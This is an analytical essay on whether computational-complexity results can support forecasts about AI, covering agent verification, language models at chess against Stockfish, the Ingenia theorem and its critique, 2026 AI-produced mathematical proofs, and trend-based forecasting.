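Sikka and Sikka also claim that agents can't in general check one another's work on hard tasks. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with all of the roughly 6 × 10^16 alternatives. They assume the agent uses no known bounds, heuristics or approximations.

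That assumption rules out nearly everything people do in practice. A standard method from 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them to larger groups. For 20 cities it takes roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. In 2006, David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points was the shortest possible.

hwayne objects that Sikka and Sikka confuse the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to check a solution. The objection doesn't quite work against the travelling salesman example, because nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a route is the shortest. But it does work against the general claim that checking an n³ task takes at least n³ steps, and multiplying tables is a counterexample. To check whether A times B equals C, we can choose a random list x of zeros and ones and compare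 A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

### Whether a language model can beat Stockfish

In 2023, a commenter on an online AI forum made a more testable forecast, that GPT would never beat the chess program Stockfish, however far its developers scaled it up. The commenter argued that a language model does a limited amount of computation per token, and chess has too many possible continuations for the model to search far ahead. The commenter accepted that a model could do more by writing out its working, but only if it fitted in the context window.

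Chess players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Ratings from different lists aren't directly comparable, but they give a rough idea of the gaps:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3652 on a list for computers |
| DeepMind's chess transformer, without search | 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess |
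| Queen, a language model with a chess network inside | 2697 or 2354, depending on the test |
| C1-4B, a language model that reasons in words | About 1110 |
| Queen without its chess network | 514 |

The reason behind the forecast turned out to be wrong. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that learned to write out a search tree as text before choosing a move. In another setup, the model guided a separate search program without a chess engine. With search, the system reached grandmaster level. Strong play doesn't always require search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites DeepMind's transformer, which has 270 million weights and reached its rating without looking ahead.

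The forecast itself has held up better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words, and named OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at the game. Several stronger general models have come out since. *CHSM8* (2026) tested C1-4B, a model trained on chess problems rather than whole games. C1-4B drew 12 of 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish and won none.

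Queen, from Princeton, is only an apparent exception. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), it reads the board through a network taken from the engine Leela Chess Zero, and that network alone is rated 2987. Without the network, Queen lost all 32 of its games. The language model mostly puts the network's evaluations into words, and loses some playing strength in doing so.

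General game-playing programs written with the help of language models have not beaten Stockfish either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its programs scored about 6 percent against Stockfish's weakest setting and zero against the middle and top settings.

None of these results shows a language model beating Stockfish at full strength by itself, but no theorem rules this out. Stockfish doesn't play perfectly, so a model only has to find somewhat better moves, and nobody has proved a minimum amount of computation for doing that. An agent that can run programs could run Stockfish, although the forecast was clearly about the model alone.

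### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues make a more sophisticated argument. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has perfect data and any learning method anyone will ever invent. Each data point, drawn from a distribution D, pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that behaves roughly as people do.

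The standard for "roughly" is very low. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are acceptable in each situation, a random guess is right one percent of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations get more complex, and the learning method only has to find such a program occasionally.

The proof links this task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of labelled examples, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to decide which is true. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that this is NP-hard. If it had an efficient solution, so would thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

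Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a good program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, a good program almost certainly wouldn't exist. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They call this the Ingenia Theorem.

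They conclude from it that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call current systems "decoys". They expect improvements to help little, because the systems will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and problem-solving.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof does not support the informal argument because the two treat D differently. The informal argument takes D to be the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof requires the learning method to handle every distribution that an efficient process can generate. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

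The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to people. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, we could prove in the same way that learning to label them is intractable, yet neural networks have been learning to do so since 2012. Guerzhoy points out that the argument would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones by their average brightness.

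Human behaviour has much structure that a learning method can use. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Designers also build helpful assumptions into their networks. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, since real engineers have worse data than their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia. But although their version of the problem is easier in some ways, it is harder in another because it requires success on every distribution. They proved that no efficient method can learn everything that an efficient program can do, which Guerzhoy notes was already well known.

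One might repair the argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need paper for this. If the data include what they write, learning may become much easier, just as parity becomes easy to learn when the training data include the intermediate steps. If the data omit the writing, some behaviour is unpredictable. For example, no method can learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret one-time pad. But this doesn't prevent anyone from building a useful or human-like AI, because other people can't predict that output either.

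This objection defeats the proof as an argument about AI, but it doesn't show that human-like AI is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved such AI is inevitable.

Their forecast, like the optimistic one about prompts, seems hard to disprove. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like must not be testing it "critically enough". Language models already predict the next word of human text far better than a random choice from their vocabulary. This success at one size doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations get more complex without limit. For the same reason, we can't use the theorem to predict failure at any particular size.

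### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics is a good test of these forecasts, because the problems are hard and a computer can check the proofs. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved:

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Rate per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Rate per year |
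|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

The 32 results in the top 100 are more than mathematicians managed from 1992 to 2025. The ranking depends on how much people had written about a problem, so it doesn't favour problems that suit AI.

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers.

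This is strong evidence against Sikka and Sikka's theorem about agents, which they could defend only by claiming that proving the Riemann hypothesis is an easier task than multiplying two tables of numbers. Seventeen million lines don't fit in a context window of a million tokens, so the work must have taken a great many passes and storage outside the model, and the limit on computation in one pass didn't matter. The proof checker also confirmed the answer without repeating the search for it, which they had said would generally be impossible.

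The TC0 bound is unaffected, because it applies to a single pass and nobody proved these theorems in a single pass.

Universality doesn't explain these results, so they don't vindicate the optimists' reasoning. Language models were just as universal in 2023, when GPT-4 usually failed to multiply four-digit numbers. Later training produced the models that could find the proofs. Reliability matters less for proofs than for most tasks, because a proof checker rejects mistakes. Computing costs were also low in many cases. For nine problems with enough data, Binder estimates that a successful solution cost $110 on average. The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, cost far more, about $2.7 million. All the premises in the first table therefore held for these problems, but we know this from the results and not from a theorem.

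The evidence on van Rooij and colleagues' forecast is less direct. Their theorem is about imitating people, and these proofs are not very human. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge hasn't published a readable account. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight and that this one gives none. All of this is consistent with saying that the machines aren't human-like. But van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that AI systems can't approximate human problem-solving because their performance won't scale up to situations of real complexity, and as a practical prediction, that has held up poorly.

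### Worst cases and typical cases

Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. The AI systems of 2026 were subject to this limit and still found important proofs. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every statement, so it doesn't stop a system from proving the ones that mathematicians care about.

Most hardness results show that any method will be slow or wrong on some inputs, but those inputs may never come up. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. But if every condition involves only two variables, a simple method solves it quickly. SAT's general hardness therefore doesn't show that a particular list of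 conditions is hard.

Hardness results also describe how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, while many practical problems have a fixed size. Chess on an n by n board provably takes exponential time as n increases, but people play on an eight by eight board, which is a single case with no growth rate. That game is still too big to solve completely, though we know this from the number of positions rather than from the theorem about larger boards.

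People also accept imperfect results. A delivery company is happy with a route one percent longer than the shortest. To win at chess, a language model only has to play better than its opponent, and a researcher who can't solve one problem can often choose another.

Some problems are exceptions, with typical cases as hard as the worst. One is tracking five books through a long list of random rearrangements, which makes it a better test of the TC0 bound than most tasks. Cryptographers look for such problems because a code that was hard to break only in rare cases would be useless. A forecast that AI won't recover a message from a properly used one-time pad is even safer, because it doesn't assume that any problem is hard. Without the key, every message of the right length is equally consistent with the encrypted text.

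### When a bound can support a forecast

To support a forecast, a bound has to cover the whole system people will use, including its tools, its memory and repeated calls to the model. It must apply to inputs of the sizes and kinds that will come up. It should rest on a proof, or at least on an assumption the forecaster would bet on. And it has to hold for every method of doing the task, not just one.

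Suppose a robot has to solve a physical Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, moving one disk at a time, and each move takes a second. Every solution has at least 1,048,575 moves, which have to happen one after another, so the job will take at least 12 days whatever program controls the robot. This forecast is valid because it rests on a minimum number of sequential steps, which training can't reduce.

The list of moves is just as long, but it doesn't have to be written in order. Each move can be worked out from its number alone, so a thousand computers could each write a different part of the list at the same time. A task that is usually done one step at a time may therefore not have to be.

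Some valid forecasts depend on conditions that could easily change. A model that can write only 64,000 tokens and has no tools can't list a million moves, but this stops being true as soon as someone raises the limit.

### Forecasting from measured trends

The alternative is to measure what systems can do and extend the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

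| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | Below 170 | Not given |

These models differ in overall ability and in their particular strengths, and neither universality nor a bound on all transformers could have predicted which would lead in mathematics. Measurements also let forecasters find out that they are wrong. In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026) discussed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether language models were particularly good at finding counterexamples, since nearly all their most famous results had been of that kind. He cautioned that the situation would change quickly. By December, Binder had enough cases to check, and found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with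 a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Forecasts that extend a trend can also fail badly. For fifty years, mathematicians resolved about one percent of the leading open problems each year. At that rate, about half a problem from the top 100 would have been solved in the six months in which 32 were. Gowers wrote that one of the problems OpenAI solved in the summer was something he "didn't necessarily expect to see solved in my lifetime". These expectations were based on a long, consistent record of what people could do without much help from AI.

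A forecaster who looked at AI systems instead would have seen much faster change. Models went from failing at multiplication in 2023 to gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That trend pointed in the right direction, but it would have been hard to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled from results in a competition for school students. The Epoch index has a similar limitation. Someone could extrapolate it to predict when a model will score 180, but not what a model with that score could do.
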